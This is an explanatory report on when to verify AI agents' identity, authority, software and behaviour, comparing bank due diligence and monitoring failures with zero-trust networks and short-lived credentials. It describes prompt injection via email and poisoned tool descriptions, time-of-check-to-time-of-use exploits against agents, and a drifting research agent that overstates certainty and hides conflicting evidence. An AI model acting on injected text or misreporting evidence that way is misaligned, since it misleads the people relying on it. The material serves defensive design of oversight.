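# Front-loaded and continuous verification in AI agent permissioning

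## What is checked, and when

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. Agents read and answer email, write and run programs, fill in web forms and pay for things. An agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, and needs access to the principal's accounts, tools or money to do much useful work. Permissioning means deciding what an agent may do, giving it the access to do it, and withdrawing that access.

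Front-loaded verification happens before or when an agent is granted access, and everyone relies on the result afterwards. Continuous verification repeats checks while the permission is in use. Most real arrangements mix the two, so whoever grants access has to decide which facts about the agent need one careful check and which need checking again.

Suppose a furniture workshop with a dozen employees hands its purchasing to an agent for 90 days. The agent has a payment card and can read and write in the workshop's mailbox, where suppliers send quotes and invoices. The owner tells it to buy timber, fittings and packaging from known suppliers, to spend no more than $500 on an order, and to ask about anything else. If the agent takes 40 actions a day, counting every message, web page and order, it will take 3,600 over the 90 days, and the owner will look at few of them.

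### Four things to verify

The owner, the card company and the suppliers have reasons to verify different things about this agent. They may want to know which agent it is, who authorised it and for what, whether it still runs on the same software and model, or how it behaves.

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Software does this with a credential, a piece of data, usually signed or secret, that proves an identity or a grant of authority. The workshop can give the agent its own account and key on day 1, and nobody needs to link the agent to that account again unless someone steals the key. However, in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards for identifying agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) cite figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, secret strings that software presents to a service.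 If the purchasing agent and the bookkeeping program share a key, checking it more often will not show which of them placed an order. An agent may also keep no memory between sessions. In that case, only the account, the configuration and any stored notes connect the agent of day 1 to the agent of day 90, and all of these can change.

Authority comes from delegation, the principal's grant of part of its own authority to the agent. The grant's scope is the actions, resources and amounts it covers. The owner can settle much of this in advance, since the terms "$500 an order, known suppliers, 90 days" stay the same once signed, but the grant's continued validity has to be checked later because the owner may revoke it on day 20 or sell the business. Someone or something must also compare each order with the scope. This step is called authorization, which means deciding whether a party may do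 the thing requested. New grants can also appear if the agent passes part of its work to a helper agent. Otsuka and colleagues state that each such step must narrow the set of permitted actions, but they found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several steps.

Attestation is signed evidence of which software, model or hardware is running. It can show on day 1 that the workshop got the system it paid for, but it goes out of date at the next update. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a public chart kept by the non-profit evaluator METR, tracks the hardest tasks that leading models can complete. METR added five models from three companies to it in the 77 days between 20 February and 8 May 2026. Vendors have reasons to switch quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, offered the new models at a lower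 price than their predecessors and with output up to 30% faster. An agent vendor that switched that week would have put a different model behind the same account name and the same card. The instructions and tools around the model are even easier to change. A model card, the usual public description of a model, doesn't help detect any of these changes because it carries no cryptographic proof that the model in service is the one described.

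Behaviour is the hardest of the four to settle early because most of it has not happened on day 1. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a research agent that passes its review and receives credentials. Six weeks later it sends a growing share of its queries to search services outside its original pattern, expresses certainty on ambiguous questions and leaves out conflicting evidence. Nobody has attacked it, the model's weights are the same, and every authentication check still passes. This kind of change in how an agent acts over time, while its identity and credentials stay the same, is usually called behavioural drift. The case is an illustration, so it doesn't show how often real agents drift. The mechanism is plausible, though, because an agent that carries forward notes and old conversations gives its model different material to work from on day 60 than on day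 1. In the workshop, much of that material will be two months of email from timber sellers.

### From a single check to constant watching

Checks can be timed in several ways between a single check at the start and continuous supervision. If the agent changes at a random moment, the number of actions it takes in its changed state depends on how long it is until the next check. The figures below are based on an agent that takes 40 actions in an eight-hour day, every day.

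| When the check happens | What the workshop might do | Average number of actions before the change comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | Test the agent on mock orders before issuing the card | About 1,800, all that remain |
| At fixed intervals | Go through the orders every week | About 140 |
| When something changes | Repeat the mock orders after each model update | None if the vendor announces the update and holds it back for the test; otherwise no limit |
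| Before each action | Compare every order with the $500 limit and the supplier list | None |
| In the background | Run a program that reads the agent's log an hour late | About 5 |

All of this holds only for changes that the check can detect. The card company can verify the card number at every purchase for 90 days without detecting a change of model. How often to check and what to check are separate choices, and frequent checks of the wrong thing are easy to mistake for close supervision.

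Frequent checks also take up people's attention. If a check before every action wrongly blocked 1% of acceptable ones (its false-positive rate), it would stop about 36 legitimate actions over the 90 days, and someone would have to deal with each. Attention runs short sooner when a person does the approving. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its models, found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One of its two proposed explanations is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

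Background monitoring avoids the delay but finds problems only after the agent has acted, which is acceptable for a badly worded email but less acceptable for a payment. The O'Reilly article argues for continuously comparing a live system with an approved baseline, claiming that a periodic audit cannot show whether the system has gradually moved away from it. That claim seems too strong, because a weekly audit that compared current orders with those from the first week could show a gradual shift, though up to a week late. Whether that is too late depends on what the agent can do with a payment card in that time.

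A system can combine checks made at different times. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which each agent worked in a sealed-off computing environment with no internet access. The researchers set this limit before the run. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, then checked each command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed every action offline.

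### How a correct check goes stale

A small version of this problem occurs in file systems. A program with high privileges checks that a user may write to a file, then opens the file. If the user swaps the file for a link to the system's password file between those steps, the program writes to the password file, which the user had no right to change. The check was correct when the program made it. Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

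Agents have the same gap, and it is usually wider because a language model may spend seconds or minutes choosing what to do next. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of this fault in agents built on language models. It defines the fault as an agent validating something outside itself, such as a file or a reply from another program, which then changes before the agent uses it. An attacker can exploit the interval to swap in a malicious configuration. Lilienthal and Hong built a test of 66 realistic user tasks and combined three countermeasures, which were rewriting the user's prompt, monitoring whether the checked state had changed, and fusing tools so that check and use happen in one call. Together, these reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. The tasks were designed to expose the fault, so the 12% figure does not estimate how often it occurs in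 everyday work. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports later work that found the fault common and exploitable in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

In a small version of the problem, the workshop's agent reads a price on a supplier's page, compares it with the limit, and places the order after the page has changed. Approval on day 1 followed by a purchase on day 90 has the same structure. Even a thorough check with a correct result supports the later purchase only if what was checked has not changed.

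The gap between a check and the action that relies on it matters more when the thing checked is likely to change. An outdated check of who owns the workshop will rarely do harm, but an outdated check of a supplier's bank details can lead the agent to pay a thief. The owner can also stop the thing from changing, for instance by contracting with the vendor for a fixed model version, though fixes will then arrive late. A spending limit enforced by the card company is better still where it applies, because the company checks the amount against the limit as it makes the payment, which leaves no gap.

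### Screening and monitoring

Economists draw a related distinction between two things the checking party cannot see, hidden type and hidden action. Before signing a policy, a car insurer does not know whether a customer is a careful or a reckless driver. This is hidden type, and the insurer deals with it by screening. It asks for the driving record, or offers a cheap policy with a large excess that mainly careful drivers will choose. After signing, the insurer does not see how the customer drives, and a customer with full cover has less reason to take care. Screening does little about this second problem, hidden action, so the insurer monitors the customer, for example with a device in the car, or leaves part of each loss with the customer.

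Front-loaded verification of an agent is mostly screening, which checks the agent's type, and continuous verification is mostly monitoring, which checks for hidden actions. The purchasing agent's type is roughly what its model and configuration tend to do when given a mailbox and a card. Its hidden actions are what it does when the owner isn't watching, for example on day 47, while the owner is at a trade fair.

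Screening should work better on agents than on people in one respect, because a vendor can run ten thousand copies of an agent through mock purchasing and count the failures, while an employer can't interview an applicant that many times. Two things weaken this advantage. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, so a credential showing what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. An agent's type can also change overnight with a model update while its credential stays the same, whereas the textbook insurer assumes that a careful driver remains careful for the length of the policy.

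Monitoring has a different weakness because it can reveal a bad agent only through what the agent does. If the first bad act is an irreversible payment, the owner discovers the problem after the money is gone. The owner also cannot rely on incentives as the insurer does. An excess or a commission influences people because they care about their own money. It may influence the agent's vendor, but it has no obvious effect on the agent, so the owner has to rely more on limits and monitoring.

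### How long agents work unattended

In the longest well-described run of late 2026, by Martin and colleagues, a team of 1,000 agents (one lead and 999 helpers) worked for 28.7 hours without steering from a researcher and produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The only prompting was 19 automatic reminders of the time left. The experiment had generous resources and a goal that a computer could check. Runs in ordinary use were much shorter at the start of the year. In Anthropic's February data on its coding agent, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped lasted about 45 seconds. The growth was in the longest stretches, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

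METR's "time horizon" figures circulate more widely, but they measure task difficulty. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which it succeeds half the time. METR says outright that this is not how long an agent can act on its own. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

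The companies' own figures are lower. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, estimates on METR's scale reach 33 times the task length OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times the length Google measured on its own. The dispute matters less for permissioning than it might seem, because an agent can hold a card for a week even if it can't complete week-long tasks.

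The purchasing agent may never work for more than a few minutes at a time, starting when an email arrives. But its permission lasts 90 days, and most of the risk grows with the length of the permission. If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm in n actions is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n. That is about 0.4% for one day's 40 actions and about 30% for all 3,600 actions over the 90 days.

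Any outside message that reaches the mailbox may contain a prompt injection, which is text written so that the agent will follow it as an instruction. A longer-lasting permission also gives outsiders more attempts, and only one needs to work.

An agent's tools can also change after they are approved. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling outside programs. The largest study covered in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found tool poisoning, in which a tool's own description carries harmful instructions, in 5.5% of them. The workshop's owner may have approved a clean catalogue-search tool on day 1, but whoever maintains that tool can rewrite it on day 30 without touching the agent, the account or the card.

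## Bank accounts: identity checks at opening and monitoring afterwards

Banks have long dealt with approvals that go out of date. A correctly identified customer can later rent the account to a criminal, lose control of it to a thief or start laundering money. Banks therefore check identity at opening and monitor the account for as long as it exists. Regulators punish banks that neglect either task, and the case documents describe in detail how these controls fail.

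### From the first check to the next review

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, sets the international standard (FATF 2012). Recommendation 10 covers customer due diligence, the checks a bank uses to learn who its customers are and keep that knowledge current. The Isle of Man GSC, a gambling regulator, summarises this as verifying identities and understanding how customers transact, so that a firm can recognise suspicious activity. The European Union has written the standard into Regulation 2024/1624 (EUR-Lex), which applies from 10 July 2027 (Deloitte Legal).

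The bank first collects the customer's name, date and place of birth, nationality and address, and compares them with a passport or an electronic identity. If the customer is a company, like the furniture workshop, the bank must also find out who ultimately owns or controls it. The regulation requires banks to finish these checks before the relationship begins, with a few exceptions, one of which lets a bank open the account early if it blocks all transactions until the checks are complete. The bank must also verify that anyone who acts for the customer has the authority to do so. Because that duty refers to persons, it fits a bookkeeper with signing rights better than an AI purchasing agent.

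The bank also has to understand what the account is for. Where necessary, it asks about the expected amounts, where the money will come from and go to, and the customer's business or occupation. It needs the answers later, when it monitors the account by comparing what the customer does with what it expected.

The bank uses this material to assign the customer a risk rating. A salaried employee with one account will normally get a low rating. A business that handles a lot of cash, or a politician with influence over public contracts, may get a higher rating, and the bank then has to make further enquiries. The rating also determines how closely the bank monitors the account and how soon it reviews the customer's file again.

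Banks use software for most of this monitoring. The US Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* from its prosecution of TD Bank describes the usual design. The software checks transactions against a set of rules, called scenarios, and raises an alert when one transaction or a series of them meets a rule's parameters. A scenario might cover cash deposits above a certain total within five days. An analyst then decides whether the activity is suspicious and whether to investigate further or report it to the authorities.

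Some of these checks run before a payment leaves the account and others run afterwards. In June, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority (AMLA) put draft guidelines out for comment in its *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, firms may combine checks before, during and after a transaction, depending on their business. EMA (2026), the trade body for electronic-money firms, told AMLA that most payment firms monitor mainly after the transaction, because holding payments during an investigation would delay legitimate ones. Some patterns also become visible only after several payments. EMA was arguing against a stricter duty for its own members, but the trade-off between checking payments before they leave and delaying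 legitimate ones is real.

Finally, the bank must update the customer's file. Article 26 of the regulation, in the EUR-Lex text, allows at most one year between updates for higher-risk customers and five years for everyone else. The bank must act sooner if there is a relevant change in a customer's circumstances, and it must screen its customers again whenever the authorities add a name to a financial sanctions list. Finansinspektionen, the Swedish regulator, divides this follow-up into two parts. The firm reassesses whether its file is still sufficient and up to date, and it compares the customer's transactions with what it expected. A five-year gap between file updates is tolerable because monitoring continues in between and much of the file changes slowly. Under the draft guidelines, as CMS describes them, a bank need not automatically collect a new passport when the old one expires, which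 makes sense because the customer is still the same person.

### Which frauds appear at which stage

The opening check works best against a person who applies in someone else's name. It is less effective against synthetic identities, which combine real and invented details into a person who does not exist, because no victim notices and complains. It cannot catch frauds that begin later, such as account takeover, in which a thief uses stolen details to control an account that its real owner opened honestly. Checking the passport again would not help, because the one on file is genuine.

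Money mules fall in between. A mule lets criminals pass money through an account, usually for a fee, and the account is often in the mule's real name. An opening check can catch a mule who already has a record of misuse at another bank, but not a student who opens an account at 18 and rents it out at 20.

Some fraudsters behave well for a long time to gain a bank's trust. A borrower might repay small loans on time for a year, receive a higher credit limit, draw all of it and disappear. Until the last week, monitoring the account would only give the bank more reason to trust the borrower.

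Cifas, a British non-profit, runs a national database in which banks, insurers, telecoms companies and other members record fraud, so its figures are a better guide than those of companies that sell detection software. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) counts more than 444,000 cases in 2025, a record. According to DIGIT, 242,000 of them (54%) were identity fraud, and more than 106,000 (about 24%) were misuse of an account or product by its genuine holder. Identity fraud and account takeover together made up 72%, so takeover was about 18%. Roughly, a little over half of the cases were for the check at opening to catch, and about two fifths involved existing accounts.

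The first half of 2026 looked similar. Cifas linked 59% of fraud-risk cases to identity fraud (*Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud*). Sims, in *Security Matters*, reports nearly 40,000 takeovers and more than 13,000 mule cases, with mule cases up 69% on the first half of 2025.

These are counts of cases across several industries, so they do not show where banks lose the most money. Only about 63,000 of the identity frauds in 2025 involved bank accounts. The counts also exclude undetected mules. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* reports a 35% fall in "false identity" filings alongside growing concern about synthetic identities. The fall could mean that criminals are creating fewer fake identities, or that the fakes are harder to detect.

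### Monzo's reliance on later monitoring

Monzo is a British bank that customers use through a phone app. It grew from 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million four years later. In July 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, fined it £21.1 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) covers Monzo's controls between October 2018 and August 2020, and Monzo's breaches of a restriction the FCA then imposed.

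Monzo required new customers to send a photograph of an identity document and a short selfie video. From early 2019 until July 2020 they did not have to pass an address check, although Monzo's policy was to serve only people living in the UK. Its systems accepted any British postcode, and applicants gave their addresses as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street and Monzo's own premises.

Monzo dropped the check because about 20% of its existing customers had failed it, and the bank concluded that failure did not reliably indicate criminality. But 47% of the customers it considered higher-risk had failed. By Bayes' rule, someone who failed was 47/20, or about 2.4 times, as likely as the average customer to be in the higher-risk group. A failed check was therefore a good reason to look more closely at a customer, though too weak a reason to refuse an account. Monzo could have kept the result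 as one input to the risk rating, but its procedures gave every personal customer the same default rating at opening, "No Identified Risk".

Monzo expected monitoring to make up for what it did not ask at opening. An internal review had concluded that customers' transactions, and their links to suspicious customers, were more useful signs of crime than onboarding checks alone. This is probably true for mules and account takeovers. But Monzo did not ask personal customers about their occupation or why they wanted the account, so its staff could not judge whether later activity was out of character. A transfer of £8,000 from abroad may be routine for an importer but unusual for a student. The FCA had raised this problem in December 2017, when it asked how Monzo could get meaningful results from monitoring without knowing what activity to expect.

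The handling of alerts was weak too. In the first half of 2019, 45% of monitoring alerts ended up "undecided". The system did not show reviewers which transaction had triggered an alert, so they had to work it out themselves. An independent reviewer later went through 30 alerts that staff had not escalated and disagreed with the outcome in 14. Thirty alerts are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they suggest that mistakes were common.

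A database check at account opening would have stopped some of these customers. In August 2018 Monzo compared a random sample of 69,685 customers with the Cifas database, and 8.72% of them matched records of suspected fraud. It did not start checking new applicants against the database until July 2020, and about 53,600 customers later failed the same screening. Monzo acknowledged that if it had joined Cifas earlier, it would have avoided opening many accounts that it later had to close. Without the check, monitoring would have had to identify such customers one account at a time, even though other firms had already recorded the suspected fraud.

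In August 2020 the FCA barred Monzo from taking on high-risk customers. By June 2022 the bank had opened 26,325 accounts in breach of the ban, partly because it did not apply the new controls to applications already in progress. Monzo has since rebuilt its controls, and the FCA lifted the last restrictions in February 2025.

### TD Bank's outdated rules

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had a qualified compliance officer, written policies and an automated monitoring system. On 10 October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme and to launder money. The Department of Justice's case summary, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, puts the combined penalties at $1.8 billion.

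The bank's admissions mainly concern what its software did not examine. From at least 2014 until late 2022, the bank added no new monitoring scenarios, removed at least nine, and made no substantive change to the parameters of the existing ones. The software also did not monitor most cheques, most transfers between accounts at the bank, or any domestic clearing-house transfers, which Americans use for wages and bills. According to the Department of Justice, 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value went unmonitored between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024, or about 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion. That total includes ordinary wages and rent, so it is a poor measure of the amount of crime. The known money-laundering networks moved about $670 million through the bank, and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, counted about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions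 that the bank should have reported.

TD Bank's monitoring of Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, shows how a monitor can run without detecting anything. The bank began offering Zelle in April 2017. In August 2020 it added Zelle payments to two "scenarios", or alert rules, written for bank wires. These raised an alert at more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days. But personal customers could move only $10,000 by Zelle in any 30 days, and suspicious Zelle payments are typically small and frequent, so almost nothing could trigger the rules. Even so, executives told a regulator in 2021 that the bank monitored Zelle with scenarios.

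A monitoring rule that produces no alerts may have nothing to report, or it may be unable to fire. A bank can tell which by testing the rule, for example by sampling transactions just below the threshold and checking whether any deserved an alert. Between 2018 and 2022, TD Bank ran such tests on only one of its roughly 40 US monitoring scenarios.

Da Ying Sze moved about $474 million through TD Bank with a network of helpers. He deposited cash in other people's accounts, some of which had operated for a while without suspicious activity. The bank's monitoring had no scenario for detecting a change in a particular customer's behaviour, which would usually be the sign that a previously clean account was being misused. Employees still noticed, and one store manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL". Throughout 2020, an executive received reports that flagged the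 network's purchases of bank cheques as extreme. She was the only recipient, but she did not read them carefully because she assumed that other executives were receiving them too.

Both banks had weaknesses at both stages. Monzo's monitoring was poor as well as its opening checks, and five TD Bank employees helped another laundering network to open and keep accounts. Each bank still relied on one stage to make up for the other. Monzo's monitoring lacked the information that a proper opening check would have collected, and no opening check at TD Bank could have revealed what an account holder would do three years after opening a legitimate account.

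### Why most alerts are false

TD Bank's managers also kept the rules narrow to save money, since someone has to review every alert. Their choices were indefensible, but the cost of reviewing alerts is real, and it arises because fraud is rare.

Suppose a bank processes N transactions, of which a share p is fraudulent. The check flags a share s of the frauds (the detection rate) and a share f of the legitimate transactions (the false-positive rate). There are pN frauds, so the check produces psN true alerts. There are (1 − p)N legitimate transactions, so it also produces (1 − p)fN false ones. The share of alerts that are real, called precision, is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts. N cancels out:

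precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If one transaction in 10,000 is fraudulent, a million transactions contain 100 frauds. A check with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 of them and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate transactions. Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts, or about 0.9%, are real. At ten minutes per alert, one reviewer would need about 1,700 hours to check them all, close to a full working year.

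| Fraud rate | Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alerts per million | False alerts per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

Catching every fraud would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. Reducing false alarms raises it a great deal, and so does applying the same check to a group in which fraud is more common. The opening check stays useful for the life of the account because it can help identify such a group. If the risk rating picks out a group with one fraud in 100 transactions, about half the alerts from that group will be real. Neither bank made much use of this. Very few of Monzo's monitoring rules used the customer's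 risk rating, and TD Bank applied the same scenarios to precious-metals dealers as to everyone else.

The anti-money-laundering industry often quotes a "false positive rate" of 95%, a rule of thumb that Biometric Update calls the industry's "dirty secret benchmark". It normally means that 95% of alerts are false, a precision of 5%, not that the software flags 95% of legitimate payments. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent and the software detects 90% of fraud, a precision of 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.17%, much lower than in the worked example.

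Low precision is acceptable if a false alert costs little. Reviewing the 10,089 alerts at £5 each would cost about £50,000, and catching 90 frauds of £1,000 each would save £90,000. But if the system automatically blocked every payment it flagged, 9,999 legitimate payments would fail. This is one reason to monitor most transactions afterwards and reserve automatic blocks for cases where missing a fraud would be expensive.

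The same arithmetic applies to the workshop. If one in 10,000 of the agent's actions is seriously harmful and the check detects 90% of those, the owner has about a 28% chance of getting at least one true alert among about 36 false ones. An owner who has dismissed 30 false alerts in a row may well dismiss the next alert without reading it.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

Banks can adjust their rules because they have examples to learn from. A customer's report of a strange payment serves as a fraud label, and members of Cifas pool hundreds of thousands of such cases a year. Before switching on a new rule, a bank can run it on old transactions to estimate s and f. Labels are worse for money laundering, which often has no victim to report it, and Monzo's "undecided" alerts would have been of little use as training data.

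Agents have no comparable shared record yet. If one action in 10,000 is seriously harmful, collecting 100 examples takes roughly a million actions, or about 280 agents doing the workshop's job for 90 days. A vendor with a thousand customers could collect that many examples, but it would need permission to see the actions, and someone would have to decide which ones were harmful.

Customers' regular habits also help banks spot unusual activity. Most people receive their wages from the same employer each month and shop in the same few places, so a large transfer to a new country stands out. An agent's habits may last only until the next model update or change of instructions. After an update, the bank can keep the old baseline and deal with a burst of false alerts, or start a new one and have little past activity to compare against for several weeks.

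A baseline that adjusts continuously avoids the burst but can miss gradual changes. FinTech Intel reports Cifas's finding that criminals now switch off account alerts and alter account details gradually to avoid detection. The same approach would work on spending. If a rule flags an account only when monthly spending more than doubles from the previous month, a thief can raise spending by half each month, from $500 to about $5,700 in six months, without triggering an alert. An agent could also drift past such a rule without any criminal involvement. The bank can limit this by also comparing each month with the first one.

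Agents are easier to monitor than people in one respect: many copies run on the same model, so a vendor can compare the workshop's agent with thousands of others. A model update should change the behavior of all the copies at about the same time, so a change in only one would deserve attention. The comparison would be rough, because a furniture workshop and a dental practice buy different things.

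The human baseline fails in a more basic way when the agent does the shopping. Card companies and online shops commonly check how a purchase is made as well as what it is for, including the device, its location, the time of day and how quickly someone moves through the pages. An agent that orders hinges at three in the morning, from a data centre in another country and within two seconds of opening the page, looks much like a script testing stolen card numbers, so it is reasonable for a fraud model trained on human shoppers to flag it. If the card company sets the model to ignore these signals for agents, thieves can use agents to avoid the checks.

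Missed fraud may be the more serious problem. When a thief takes over a person's account, the device or location often changes, which helps the bank notice. When a prompt injection takes over an agent, the order can still come from the usual account and machine, with the usual key and at the usual speed, so the signals that normally distinguish a thief from a customer would show nothing unusual.

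That leaves the content of the order, which is easier to check for the workshop than for most bank customers. The workshop's terms (known suppliers and at most $500 an order) are far more precise than what a bank usually learns about the purpose of an account. Software can compare each purchase with these terms from day 1 without any history of normal behaviour, and some new payment standards for agents work this way. The comparison would still allow a $480 order to a familiar timber merchant for wood the workshop doesn't need.

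## Zero-trust networks: a decision at each request and withdrawal on new evidence

Banks keep an account open while they monitor it and intervene when something looks wrong. On many company networks, software now makes a new decision on each request to access a file or program, and administrators can withdraw an earlier permission within minutes.

Older networks guarded only their outer edge. An employee who logged in from outside, or plugged in a laptop at the office, could then reach a wide range of systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares this with an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is trusted. A thief with one stolen password could also move from system to system. Guarding the edge also did little to protect remote workers and cloud services, which were outside it.

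NIST, the US standards agency, published *Zero Trust Architecture*, usually called SP 800-207. It combined older ideas. The Jericho Forum had argued in 2004 against trusting anyone because of their place in a network, and John Kindervag later coined the name "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. An organisation that follows the approach assumes that an attacker is already inside its network. It gives a laptop no extra trust for being on the office network, and access to one system does not carry over to the next.

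Zero trust leaves much of the timing of repeat checks to each organisation. SP 800-207 defines zero trust in terms of decisions on each request, but one of its seven tenets grants access for a whole session, based on an evaluation that may have happened "sometime recently". Within a session, each organisation chooses what triggers another check, such as a time limit, a request for something new or odd behaviour. NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, part of a later practice guide, describes zero trust as a set of concepts and principles with no technical specifications to comply with. Buyers can therefore learn little from a "zero trust" label about how often a product makes checks.

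### One request, step by step

Suppose the furniture workshop keeps its supplier ledger, with prices and bank details, on a zero-trust system. On day 30 the purchasing agent needs to look up a timber merchant.

The agent's request goes to a policy enforcement point, a gateway that is the only way into the ledger. The gateway opens and closes connections but leaves the decision to a policy decision point, which has two parts. The policy engine checks the request against the organisation's rules and logs its decision. The policy administrator, which is also software, carries out the decision. If the engine approves, the administrator creates a credential for the session and signals the gateway to let the agent through. These components communicate on a separate channel, so the agent has no direct route to the engine.

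The engine uses five kinds of information, and any of them may have changed since day 1.

| Input | What the engine looks at | What could change it by day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The resource, and the software and version making the request | An update to the agent's program |
| Records about the requester | The agent's account, its privileges and sometimes its past behaviour | The owner withdraws a privilege |
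| Records about the machine | Installed software, security patches, location | Someone installs an unapproved program |
| The ledger's own requirements | The strength of login it demands, the locations it accepts | The bookkeeper tightens the rules |
| Threat intelligence | Reports of new attacks, flaws and malicious software | Researchers find a flaw in a program the agent uses |

The decision can also change after the connection opens. The administrator can pause a session until the requester authenticates again, or have the gateway close it after a security alert.

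Some engines require a request to meet every criterion, while others add up a weighted score and compare it with a threshold. Whether the engine takes history into account probably matters more. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. If that account suddenly opens more than 100, an engine that judges each request alone will allow them all, because the officer is authorised to open any one of them. An engine that keeps a history can raise an alert but, like a bank's monitoring software, it needs a stable baseline of normal behaviour.

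Checking every request can block legitimate work. Rose and colleagues expect the engine to wrongly refuse requests during an initial tuning period. The whole organisation also comes to depend on the decision point, and if it goes offline, people may be unable to work.

### Credentials that expire quickly

Once the engine has approved a request, the requester usually carries a token, and many services accept it without consulting the issuer. Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, issues tokens of this kind. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), which reports tests by the security firm ERNW, explains that the receiving service checks the token's signature and reads the permissions and expiry time from the token itself. This creates another gap between time of check and time of use. If an administrator disables the account a minute after Entra ID issues the token,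 a thief who holds it can normally keep using it for up to 90 minutes.

One remedy is to make credentials expire sooner, as SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, or "workloads", does. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how SPIRE, a widely available implementation, issues an identity. An administrator first registers the program with properties that identify it, such as the user account it runs under and its location on disk. A SPIRE helper program on each machine then proves to a central server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, for example, it presents an identity document that the server verifies with Amazon. When a program asks for its identity, the helper gets details of its process from the operating system and hands over the credential only if they match the registered properties.

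SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists default lifetimes of one hour for these credentials as certificates and five minutes as JWTs, a common format for signed tokens. SPIFFE recommends certificates where possible because anyone who intercepts a token can use it, whereas using a certificate also requires its private key. Private keys can also be stolen, and CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* gives this as the reason for short lifetimes, since a stolen key is useless after it expires.

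But hourly renewal would not reveal a new model behind the workshop's agent. If the agent is a small program that calls a model on the vendor's servers, its user account and disk location stay the same when the model changes. A SPIRE server that relies on those two properties will keep renewing the credential.

### How long a stolen token stays useful

If a thief steals a token at a random moment in its lifetime L, the time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to L, with an average of L/2.

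| Token | Lifetime | Average time left for the thief |
|---|---|---|
| A key issued for the agent's whole job | 90 days | 45 days |
| The longest-lived Microsoft access token described below | 28 hours | 14 hours |
| An ordinary Microsoft access token | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| A SPIRE token in JWT format | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Moving from a 90-day key to one-hour tokens cuts the average exposure by a factor of 2,160, even if no one notices the theft. Lifetimes can't shrink indefinitely, because shorter ones require more renewals, and each renewal could fail. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". Even in five minutes, a program can copy a lot of data.

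### Signals that withdraw access

The other remedy is to tell services when to stop accepting a token. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) sets out a common format for these messages. The final text is dated 29 August 2025. According to Tulshibagwale (2025), the profile and two companion specifications took more than six years and involved tens of companies.

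The profile, known as CAEP, calls the sender a transmitter and the recipient a receiver. The transmitter is often the service where users log in, but it can be any cooperating system with relevant news, such as one that monitors company laptops. There are eight types of event:

- The transmitter has revoked a session, established one or seen one in use.
- A credential has changed, such as a password or certificate.
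- A claim inside a token has changed, such as the user's role.
- The user has logged in by a stronger or weaker method than before.
- A device has started or stopped complying with company rules.
- The risk level of a user, device or other subject has changed.

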